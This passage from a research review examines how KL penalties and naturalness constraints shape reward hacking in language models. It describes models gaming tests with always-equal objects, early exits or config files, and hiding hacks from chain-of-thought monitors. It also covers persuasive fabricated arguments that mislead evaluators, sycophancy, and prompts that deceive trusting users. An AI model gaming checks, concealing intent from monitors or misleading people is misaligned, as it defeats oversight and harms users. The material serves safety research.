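When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty made little difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by eight points. The smaller model answered only 3% of questions correctly at the start, and a KL penalty also keeps good answers rare if they were rare before training.

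The AlpacaFarm results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues stopped the AlpacaFarm runs early, based on the win rate during training, and runs with a KL penalty still did better than runs without one. If the penalty only imitated early stopping, it should have added little. The training algorithms may explain the conflict. Unlike PPO, the simpler algorithm that Ackermann and colleagues used doesn't limit how far each update can move the model, so an explicit penalty had more effect.

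The advantage of gradient regularisation over the KL penalty is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers tuned both penalties for AlpacaFarm but neither for GSM8K, where the KL runs also used a lower learning rate. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final answers, so an exploit that relied on GPT-4.1 Nano's errors would have counted as an improvement.

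Their experiments with reference resets test more directly whether closeness to the original model is what matters. About every 200 steps, they replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current version of the model being trained. The penalty still slowed each stage of training, but it no longer tied the model to its original way of writing. Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the three other models also improved, and the third, which already won 82.5%, stayed about the same.

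In theory, resets should amount to nothing more than a weaker penalty. Each stage multiplies the model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k stages

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β),

which is the optimal model for an ordinary penalty of β/k. In practice, a fixed penalty didn't match the resets at any weight the researchers tried, and neither did a penalty that they weakened on the same schedule. The proxy scores were similar with and without resets, but the gold score was much higher with them. Two models with the same proxy score can therefore contain very different amounts of exploitation, and here the model with the looser tie to the original text contained less.

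Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the flatter regions that training reaches between resets. Their theory covers only errors that form sharp peaks, and this gap matters for fluent exploits. They acknowledge that gradient regularisation could favour a broad region where the score is wrong throughout, though they did not observe this. A general bias towards flattery might create such a region, since a flattering answer can score well in many different wordings. An exploit that depends on an odd arrangement of brackets is more likely to be a narrow peak.

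### The comparison that nobody has made

The most direct test of the displacement claim would be to train the same model against the same score under several KL weights, then have people sort the remaining exploits into gibberish, odd formatting, padding, flattery and falsehood. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Some researchers have varied the KL weight and counted exploits or measured the loss in quality. Others have catalogued the exploits that appear in training but did not vary the KL weight.

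*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies tasks in which a checker accepts or rejects each answer. Correct answers and hacks that fool the checker get the same score, so the formula for the optimal model implies that a KL penalty should preserve the reference model's ratio of hacks to correct answers. The experiments showed this. In one setting, training without a penalty reduced the share of hacks among accepted answers by about 10 percentage points from the reference model's level. A penalty with β = 0.3 brought the share back to that level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

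A strong penalty can thus restore exploits that training would have removed. In other settings in the same work, hacks came to dominate during unpenalised training, so returning to the original mixture would be an improvement there. In both cases, the remaining hacks are ones the original model already produced. This agrees with the displacement claim about where surviving exploits come from, but the experiment did not measure how hard they are to notice.

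For open-ended writing, Rafailov and colleagues provide the nearest evidence. They measured how much more probable each answer was under a DPO-trained model than under the reference model, and tested how well its length alone predicted this. Length was a better predictor in models with tighter KL budgets and in smaller models. They hypothesise that a model with limited room to change relies more on simple features of the preference data. In such data, people often prefer longer answers.

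This fits the idea that a constraint pushes optimisation towards exploits in ordinary language, because a padded summary can consist entirely of normal sentences. But the measure shows only the share of a model's change that length can explain, not how large that change is, so a tightly constrained model may have changed very little, mostly by writing more. Longer answers are also not always worse. Padding is among the easiest fluent exploits to detect, since a developer can find it by counting words. Correcting for length didn't stop over-optimisation in these experiments, so the models must also have been exploiting something else, which Rafailov and colleagues did not identify.

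## Whether fluent wrong answers fool human evaluators more often

Most training experiments so far have used a stronger model's scores as the true value, so they could not show whether a person would have noticed the remaining exploits. Testing that requires tasks with known answers and people who judge a model's outputs without being told those answers.

### Two tasks with known answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is whether an output is correct, the human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the training reward is an automatic imitation of that judgement. They suspected that the training reward would have the same weaknesses as human judgement, so a model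 that learned to exploit it would also learn to mislead people.

The first task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model saw the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's unit tests, which run the program on given inputs and check its outputs. Each problem had 34 unit tests on average.

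Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately against two reward models. One was task-specific and trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments. The other was general and trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people check code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers used whether a program passed its two easiest tests as the proxy score. This score correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

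The researchers hired 35 evaluators for question answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

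| Task and proxy score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups while correctness barely changed. The last column shows the false-positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a harder mix of questions can't explain the increase. By the detection arithmetic used earlier, training would have had to remove more than a third of the wrong outputs in most of these set-ups to keep the number of approved wrong outputs from growing.

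The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used their full three minutes on questions, spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the set-up, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model. But there were only ten programmers, and the programming result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

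Even before reinforcement learning, the model wrote fluently enough that evaluators approved more than 40% of its wrong answers. They had three minutes, far too little time to read a 5,000-token passage properly, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

### How the wrong answers persuaded

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of precise economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. Evaluators often dismissed the starting model's inventions as irrelevant or nonsensical. The starting model also sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, while the trained model kept to its choice. The trained model's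 fallacies were also harder to spot.

The trained model's programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the problem's real tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the real ones.

The trained programs were also harder to read, with more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions. In the same example, the starting model had put the faulty logic in a clearly named function where evaluators could find it. The trained model used nested loops, so the evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their tests. The awkward form helped hide the error here, although under the displacement claim odd form is a warning. A constraint that kept programs readable might have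 made these exploits easier to catch.

Wen and colleagues also tried automatic detection with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Their probe did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

### What the experiment leaves open about constraints

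Wen and colleagues do not report a KL coefficient in the main text or the appendix. They state only that they trained with PPO "following common RLHF practices", which often include a KL penalty. They did not compare runs with and without a constraint or vary its strength. The experiment can therefore show that fluent exploits arise and mislead people, but not that a naturalness constraint causes the exploits.

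Their one informative comparison varied the score rather than the constraint. They trained further models on the oracle reward, which is whether the answer or program is correct, and had people evaluate the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxy scores. These runs presumably used the same constraint as the others, whatever it was. If so, the constraint alone doesn't produce persuasive errors, and the flawed score was a necessary part of the cause.

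Some of the improvement in the false-positive rate may have come from weaker arguments rather than greater honesty. The oracle reward gave the question-answering model no incentive to write a good argument, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure, which counted as not approving the answer.

### A score that never saw the story

The question-answering results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment using its published code. They reproduced the basic pattern for the general reward model, in which the proxy score rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each model they trained answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues released chose B 88.5%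 of the time.

The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, roughly a tenth of the average story length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both the full and the shortened stories, and it labeled the shortened version as lacking enough information to answer the question in about 86–88% of the examples. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story.

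In most cases, the model had no way to find the right answer and the reward model had no way to check it. The reward model could still favour arguments that sounded right, so training had little else to improve. People who could see the story but had no time to read it were in a similar position, which may be why the same arguments persuaded them.

Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper, by Wen and colleagues, never mentions these choices. This is slightly too strong, since a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the inputs to the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the omission was shorthand.

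Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. The proxy score rose too, so optimising it now improved accuracy. The picture reward in the translation game also worked by basing the score partly on what the text was about.

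In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the reasoning step, but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but they again report no reward hacking. So the missing stories can't be the only reason accuracy fell in the original set-up. The older model or the lack of a reasoning step must also have contributed, and they did not test which.

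They also define reward hacking narrowly in that run, as a proxy score that rises while accuracy falls. In the broader sense, a model is still exploiting the score if its accuracy stays flat while the score rises. Wen and colleagues originally reported something close to this, as approval rose while correctness hardly changed.

### What survives the re-examination

Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in only one of the three set-ups and ran no human study, so nobody knows how often evaluators would approve the repaired model's remaining errors. The model is right 72% of the time, but it may still argue persuasively for its wrong answers. Even if evaluators approved 70% of those wrong answers, as they did in the original experiment, approved errors would make up about 20% of all answers. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong and evaluators approved 47% of them, so approved errors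 made up about 24% of all answers. Evaluators could therefore approve a larger share of wrong answers than before training and still approve fewer wrong answers in total.

The programming result is less damaged. The code cut about 35% of the prompts short, but most problem descriptions were complete, and the proxy score came from running real tests. But the code also limited each program to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. If they are right, the length limit partly caused the trained model's awkward style. They did not retrain the programming model to test this.

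Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of the design, arguing that people with little time can't check a long text either. The first author also pointed to earlier work in which the judges did not see the whole story. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other information about whether an argument was correct.

The defence is reasonable for the reward model, because real human feedback often comes from people who haven't checked. It is much weaker for the model being trained, because a developer who wants correct answers about a text will normally let the model read it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimisation produces persuasive errors when neither the model nor the score has access to the truth, but it doesn't show much about how often this happens in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human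 feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and they think the risk is plausible for future models.

### Flattery that passed the tests

A case from production avoids this artificial set-up but has no controls. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

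The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

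Before launch, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions. The small group of users who tried it in A/B tests also seemed to like it. No evaluation in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

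The A/B test was a weak check on this failure because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. Any flattery the model had learned from users' ratings would therefore tend to improve its test results too.

People noticed the problem quickly after the launch. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas.

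OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also committed to giving testers' impressions more weight, planned an optional trial phase for users before some launches, and said it would revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

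Flattery is a fluent exploit, so the case supports the displacement claim about the kind of exploit that appears. It gives less support to the idea that such exploits stay hidden. A single flattering answer may please the person who receives it, but flattery across millions of conversations is easy to notice. The tone had made some testers wary even before the launch, so an exploit written in normal English can still be noticeable from its style. OpenAI's two posts do not discuss a KL penalty or any other naturalness constraint, so they offer no evidence that one contributed to the flattery.

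### How often people catch errors in ordinary prose

Studies of human detection don't usually involve optimisation, but they give realistic catch rates. One of the lowest comes from *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), in which people studied a scientific or technical subject online with a chatbot that made factual errors. The learners had reading materials and internet access. Each chatbot response had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage its use. Learners had on average only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to a Stevens Institute of Technology news release.

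That is well below the catch rates in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and the difference in task probably explains much of the gap. Their evaluators had to give a verdict on every output. The learners were trying to learn something and had to suspect an error without being prompted. Some may also have noticed an error and not bothered to report it. Developers who spot-check outputs are more like the evaluators, while most chatbot users are more like the learners.

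People who are looking for errors also miss many of them when the surrounding text is sound. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had annotators mark factual errors in long medical answers from chatbots. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed the candidate errors. The annotators had frequently missed errors that the reviewers confirmed. An AI judge found additional candidates but missed some errors that the annotators had caught. If a study's gold labels come from one person's reading, they will leave out the best-hidden errors and make detection look easier than it is.

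Other studies found people better at spotting errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers who used an AI assistant's recommendations to check legal cases against a list of requirements caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Participants in *But it sounded confident* often recognised inaccurate medical advice. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants who saw web search results were better at detecting a model's false statements, and they rated the model lower than the other participants did. A reward model trained on ratings from people who don't check the model's claims will therefore tend to score errors too highly.

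None of these catch rates establishes that fluency itself is what fools people. To test that, researchers would have to present the same error in both polished and clumsy prose. The nearest evidence is mixed:

- Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can supply without being right.
- In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, people detected more errors involving logical fallacies when the chatbot wrote less.
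- A confident tone made little difference in *But it sounded confident*, but participants tended to perceive the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative, so the comparison was a weak one.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language makes doctors defer more to a machine's mistakes, but found no study that had tested this directly. It does describe an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Each suggestion was only a category on a standard scale, with no prose. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Trust in the source was therefore enough to mislead readers without fluent writing.

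## Whether a KL penalty hides reward hacking from monitors of the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can check it for signs of exploitation, usually with a monitor, which is another language model that flags anything like a plan to cheat a test. Monitoring works only if the reasoning is legible, meaning the monitor can follow it, and faithful, meaning it matches what the model then does. A KL penalty should help legibility because it keeps text close to ordinary language, but experiments at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggest that it can harm faithfulness.

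### Coding tasks with three loopholes

The effect first appeared as a side result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) were trying to reproduce an Anthropic experiment with open models. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on programming problems, giving 4 points for code that passed the tests and 1 point for putting the reasoning in the required format.

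The environment had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a configuration file that altered the test results. The system prompt described these hacks, included a request not to use them and emphasized that the model's reasoning must match its output. The problems were hard enough that the models solved fewer than 2% of them honestly, so hacking was the only reliable way to earn the 4 points.

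The researchers noticed in transcripts that some models worked earnestly on the problem in their reasoning but then submitted a hack. This seemed to happen more with a KL penalty. Their follow-up for UK AISI, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (June 2026), repeated the training with and without the penalty and held everything else constant. It used three random seeds for Olmo-3-32b and one for Qwen-2.5-32b. An AI monitor marked the reasoning as unfaithful if it didn't match the code, whether the model hacked without mentioning it or planned a hack and didn't carry it out.

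This is the most direct test of the displacement claim so far, because only the constraint changed and the researchers measured both how often the models hacked and whether their reasoning mentioned it. The evidence that the constraint could hide here is an honest model's statement, in good English, that it is about to cheat, whereas in earlier sections the evidence was gibberish.

### More silence, about as much hacking

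UK AISI describes Olmo's reasoning as fully faithful in the runs without the penalty, and it was less faithful in all the runs with it. Qwen's reasoning was unfaithful about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% of the time with it. UK AISI suspects that earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems had made Qwen tend to write them.

The penalty did not prevent hacking in the earlier post by Golechha and colleagues, where all four models learned to hack at most penalty weights. The smaller Olmo-7B hacked at similar rates with no penalty (β = 0) and with β at 0.02. But models learned to hack faster when β was lower, and in tests of weights up to 0.1 on the larger Olmo, the lower weights led to hacking most consistently.

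This modestly supports the shrinkage claim. We can't tell from it whether a stronger penalty would have steered the models towards real solutions, because they found almost none to learn from. A low rate of hacking at one point in training also may not last. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero, and the model then learned to hack again, more robustly than before.

Suppose a model hacks 100 times with or without the KL penalty, and a monitor reads only its reasoning. If unfaithful reasoning never mentions the hack, the monitor could find about 30 of Qwen's hacks without the penalty and almost none with it. The penalty would have to prevent about 30 of the 100 hacks just to keep the number of missed hacks from rising. Olmo's reasoning mentioned nearly all its hacks without the penalty, so the penalty would have to prevent almost every hack to do the same.

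The penalty removed the evidence of all three hacks from the model's reasoning but left it in the code, so a monitor that also reads the code has a much better chance of catching them. Someone who knows about the hacks can search for them there. Reading the code helps little when nobody knows about the loophole, because the model's own description of the exploit may be the easiest way to discover it.

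Silent hacking also has causes other than a KL penalty. Qwen hacked silently without one, and the larger Olmo apparently did too, in a variant of the experiment that Golechha and colleagues ran by accident. They had taught the model about the loopholes through some 70,000 synthetic documents and then described the loopholes again in the prompt. The evidence that Olmo didn't mention its hacking comes from a simple keyword search. Anthropic also found low faithfulness in its own models. When it rewarded an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers, the faithfulness of the model's reasoning rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

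### Why the penalty favours silence

The reward for passing the tests depends only on the code, so a hack earns 4 points whether or not the reasoning mentions it. The KL penalty breaks the tie. It amounts to an extra reward on each token t of

−β · log(π(t)/π_ref(t)),

where both probabilities depend on the preceding text. A token that the optimised model now writes much more often than the reference model lowers this reward. The reference model usually reasons about solving the problem, so text that plans a hack is expensive and an ordinary attempt at a solution is cheap.

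UK AISI describes this with a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, which splits the total reward into two parts:

R = R_out + R_cot.

The reward R_out depends on the prompt and the output, and the reward R_cot depends on the prompt and the chain of thought. They conflict if reasoning that scores well on R_cot can't describe the computation needed to score well on R_out. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that training on conflicting rewards makes reasoning obscure or unfaithful. The KL penalty acted as an R_cot that discouraged talk of hacking, although nobody at UK AISI wrote one. It conflicts with R_out whenever R_out favours a hack.

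With β at 0.02, the KL penalty made up only 2–3% of the total training loss. But it doesn't have to outweigh the reward for hacking to change the model's reasoning, if the model can get that reward whether or not its reasoning reveals the hack.

UK AISI considered three other explanations for the unfaithful reasoning. The models might have started with a strong habit of describing honest work, memorised three hacks that worked on every problem, or worked out the hacks internally without needing to write anything. Any of these could contribute, but they don't explain why Olmo's reasoning stayed faithful without the penalty. The researchers found that reasoning tokens diverged much less from the reference model when the reasoning was unfaithful than when it was faithful. They favour the view that the penalty suppresses words about hacking that the model would otherwise write, though they say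 a clear explanation needs more experiments.

But the formula for the optimal penalised model implies that, when it hacks, it would mention the hack exactly as often as the reference model does when it hacks. Suppose the reference model plans a hack in one answer in 1,000 and then writes it half the time, but writes a hack after honest reasoning in only one answer in a million. Counting reasoning and code together, the planned hack has a surprise of 7.6 nats and the hack after honest reasoning has 13.8. A penalty on the whole text should therefore fall much less heavily on the planned hack.

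Training may miss that optimum because a penalty like the one UK AISI used normally penalises each token only for its own divergence. The plan is penalised by 6.9 nats and gets no credit for reducing the penalty on the code by 13.1 nats. If this is what happened, a penalty that credited the reasoning for making the code less surprising would hide less of the reward hacking. UK AISI did not test this, and the numbers here are invented.

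### Hacks that need written reasoning

The tie exists only if the model can hack without writing out how. If it has to work through the exploit in text, leaving out that reasoning makes the hack fail and loses the 4 points, far more than the model could save on the penalty. UK AISI expects faithful reasoning in that case, even under a KL penalty. The researchers cite Emmons and colleagues (2025), who made exploits harder until models had to reason to find them. The models then had more trouble evading monitors.

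UK AISI tested how often current models need to write out their reasoning to find an exploit. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini several sets of tasks with known exploits and had them answer without reasoning. The models could almost always find the exploit. This measures ability, since safety training would usually stop these models from using the exploits. The result suggests that many realistic exploits are simple enough to leave no trace in the reasoning, and the share will probably grow as models get better at answering without it.

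It is unclear whether developers of the leading models face this problem. UK AISI reports that most open training pipelines, such as those of DeepSeek and Kimi, include a KL penalty or something close to it, but the largest companies don't publish such details. DAPO, the training algorithm that UK AISI used, omits the penalty by default. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of early reasoning models often dropped it to help the model learn. The lecture adds that constraints are now coming back as models learn to use tools, but these limit drift from the model that generated the training samples rather than from a fixed reference model. Such constraints should be less likely to pull reasoning back to its original wording.

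UK AISI also doubts how closely its set-up resembles production. Anthropic's real training environments had contained the same three hacks, but the hacks were easy and worked on every problem, which makes them unusually simple to memorise. Some companies say they don't optimise the chain of thought, and UK AISI still argues that anyone who makes this claim should also report KL penalties and similar hidden pressures.

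Training pressure on a model's reasoning doesn't always make the model measurably harder to monitor. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let some graders see models' reasoning during training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. But OpenAI also found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, so the pressure may have been very weak. By contrast, a KL penalty acts on every token of the reasoning.

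### Two remedies

The obvious remedy is to drop the KL penalty, but the model's reasoning may then drift away from readable language. UK AISI tried two remedies that keep the penalty.

In one, the penalty applied only to the code, which roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning in Olmo, to about 50%. If suppressed reasoning fully explained the unfaithfulness, the rate should have fallen to its level with no penalty, so something else must also have contributed, which UK AISI doesn't identify.

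In the other, the model lost 0.5 points whenever the monitor judged its reasoning unfaithful. This was much less than the 4 points it gained for a successful hack, but it made the reasoning almost fully faithful. As with the KL penalty, a small term in the reward can determine how the model reasons when the large term is the same either way. The model kept hacking and now wrote about it openly, which helps a monitor but does not reduce exploitation.

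UK AISI is unsure whether rewarding faithfulness is wise, because the AI judge's verdict is another proxy score. The same judge supplied the training signal and measured the result, so a model that had only learned to satisfy the judge would also have looked faithful. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, gives reason for concern. Training against a monitor of the model's reasoning helped under light pressure, but under too much pressure models hid their intent and kept hacking. OpenAI penalized signs of hacking, whereas UK AISI penalized failure to disclose it, so the incentive to hide is weaker in UK AISI's setup.

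A model can also mention a hack in its reasoning without relying on that reasoning for its answer. UK AISI's monitor can only compare the two texts, whereas *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures reliance directly from gradients, which track how much the answer would change if its inputs changed. The paper's measure based on KL divergence became unstable when reinforcement learning had made the model nearly certain of its answers.

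### Open hackers were more misaligned

Training a model to hack sometimes makes it behave badly on tasks unrelated to code. Golechha and colleagues had measured this with a separate set of tests, such as whether the model would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. In the follow-up, Olmo models that hacked with fully faithful reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of those that hacked silently, which is the most awkward result for anyone who wants hacking to be visible.

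The missing penalty can't be the whole reason, because the rate was also much higher in the model trained with a KL penalty and a reward for faithfulness. UK AISI suggests that a model that repeatedly reasons its way to cheating learns the intention more deeply, while one that hacks silently may only have memorised a trick. On that view, developers who value monitoring face a trade-off, because the KL penalty makes hacking harder to see but also limits how far the bad behaviour spreads.

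I would not rely on the factor of three, given the results in the earlier post. Olmo-7B's reasoning was substantially less faithful with the penalty, but its average misalignment was 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. The tests could also understate misalignment in models that have learned to keep their reasoning conventional. The judge flagged an answer only if it showed clearly bad intent, and these models may show less of any bad intent they have.

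### Keeping reasoning readable

A monitor needs legible reasoning before it can benefit from faithful reasoning, and here the case for naturalness constraints is stronger. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models that earn reward only for a correct final answer. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts of KL(P_human‖π),

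where P_human is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from a KL penalty, so it is large when a model rules out things that people do write.

When the reward depends only on a model's answers, its reasoning can provably drift any distance from human language as long as the answers stay right. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples puts a finite limit on this drift. The proof shows only that unlimited drift is possible. A KL penalty adds the pressure against drift that the reward lacks.

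In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, drift was greater under reinforcement learning than under imitation when the task was too new for the model to rely on what it already knew. Separate runs on the same data also developed different linguistic habits. They warn that even a monitor trained on the same tasks might therefore be unable to follow another model's reasoning. If so, removing the KL penalty to keep reasoning faithful could also make it unreadable to the monitor.

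Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they take this as a sign that monitorability can't improve without reducing performance. The theorem is weaker than it sounds. By their definition, a model that reasons in flawless English and never gives a wrong answer has infinite drift, because people sometimes give wrong answers. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, and that they haven't established how much a given limit lowers the reward. They cite better evidence of a tradeoff from DeepSeek, where a penalty for mixing languages made a model's reasoning more readable but its performance worse.

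In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, Julian H, RohanS and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics problems, using eight KL coefficients from −0.1 to 0.1. A negative coefficient rewards the model for diverging from the reference model, so those runs show what happens when training pushes against naturalness.

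The models often kept solving the problems and earned the extra reward in the easiest way, by adding junk. One correctly worked out that a week's activities would take 8 hours, then repeated the same two punctuation marks hundreds of times. The reasoning that produced the answer usually stayed readable. When the researchers made sampling less random during training (a temperature of 0.3), models with a coefficient of −0.05 often remained fully legible to the end.

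A high sampling temperature and a bonus for varied text produced more thorough gibberish. Strings of foreign characters and programming terms appeared in the middle of sentences, but the steps of the calculation were still there in English. The model seemed to ignore the rest, and a monitor could have ignored it too.

These results give only indirect support for the KL penalty as an aid to legibility. For ordinary positive coefficients, the researchers compared two ways of applying the penalty, measuring accuracy and how well the model could avoid a word on request. They did not show that a positive penalty kept reasoning readable when it would otherwise have become unreadable. They also used small models and easy problems. In larger models, strange text can affect the result. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), where deleting the illegible parts of the reasoning considerably reduced performance.

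### Exploits written out as instructions

Ordinary language can also expose exploitation when the optimiser has to put what it learns into words. Biddulph and Carroll showed this in 2026 by optimising a model's system prompt while leaving its weights unchanged. They used GEPA, in which a language model repeatedly revises the prompt to raise a proxy score. Any strategy it discovers has to go into the prompt, because nothing else changes.

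They built three environments with flawed scores:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following it.
- Simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, and the score rewarded agreement with users who had trusted AI advice in the past.
- A model built chains of linked words and then criticised its own work, which gave it a reason to hide weak links from an AI grader.

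In most cases where an optimised prompt led to frequent hacking, the prompt described the hack. Models that hacked at similar rates after reinforcement learning mentioned the hack less consistently in their reasoning. The difference was largest with the simulated users. One optimised prompt included instructions to debunk a suspicion if the user checked facts or consulted professionals, and to confirm it if the user relied on blind trust. The models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting users differently.

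A developer can edit such a prompt, which is much easier than deleting an exploit from a model's weights. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the instructions that described hacking, the model generally hacked less and kept its legitimate gains.

The comparison somewhat favours prompts, since the researchers chose environments where a model can hack without reasoning about it. UK AISI's results suggest that a chain of thought is least informative in such environments. Readable text reveals an exploit if the exploit has to be written out in it, as in an optimised prompt or in reasoning that a model needs in order to hack. If the model's weights can encode the strategy, a naturalness constraint can leave the text looking ordinary while the behaviour changes.

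Prompt optimisation also has limits. In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so some strategies may be hard to put into words or hard for this method to find. Using examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the difference in reward. An optimised prompt may also leave out a hack that the model already uses without being told. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the prompt didn't need to encourage it. Removing the main description of a hack sometimes left other phrases that encouraged it indirectly, though less strongly.

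## What perplexity filters do to deliberately adversarial text

People who attack language models also optimise text against a score. In a common attack, they append a string to a harmful request, and an optimiser adjusts the string until the model is likely to comply. The early strings were gibberish, so defenders tried rejecting prompts whose perplexity was above a limit. Their results are separate evidence on naturalness constraints, because attackers search for failures deliberately, whereas the failures in a training run arise by accident.

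### Scoring the worst window

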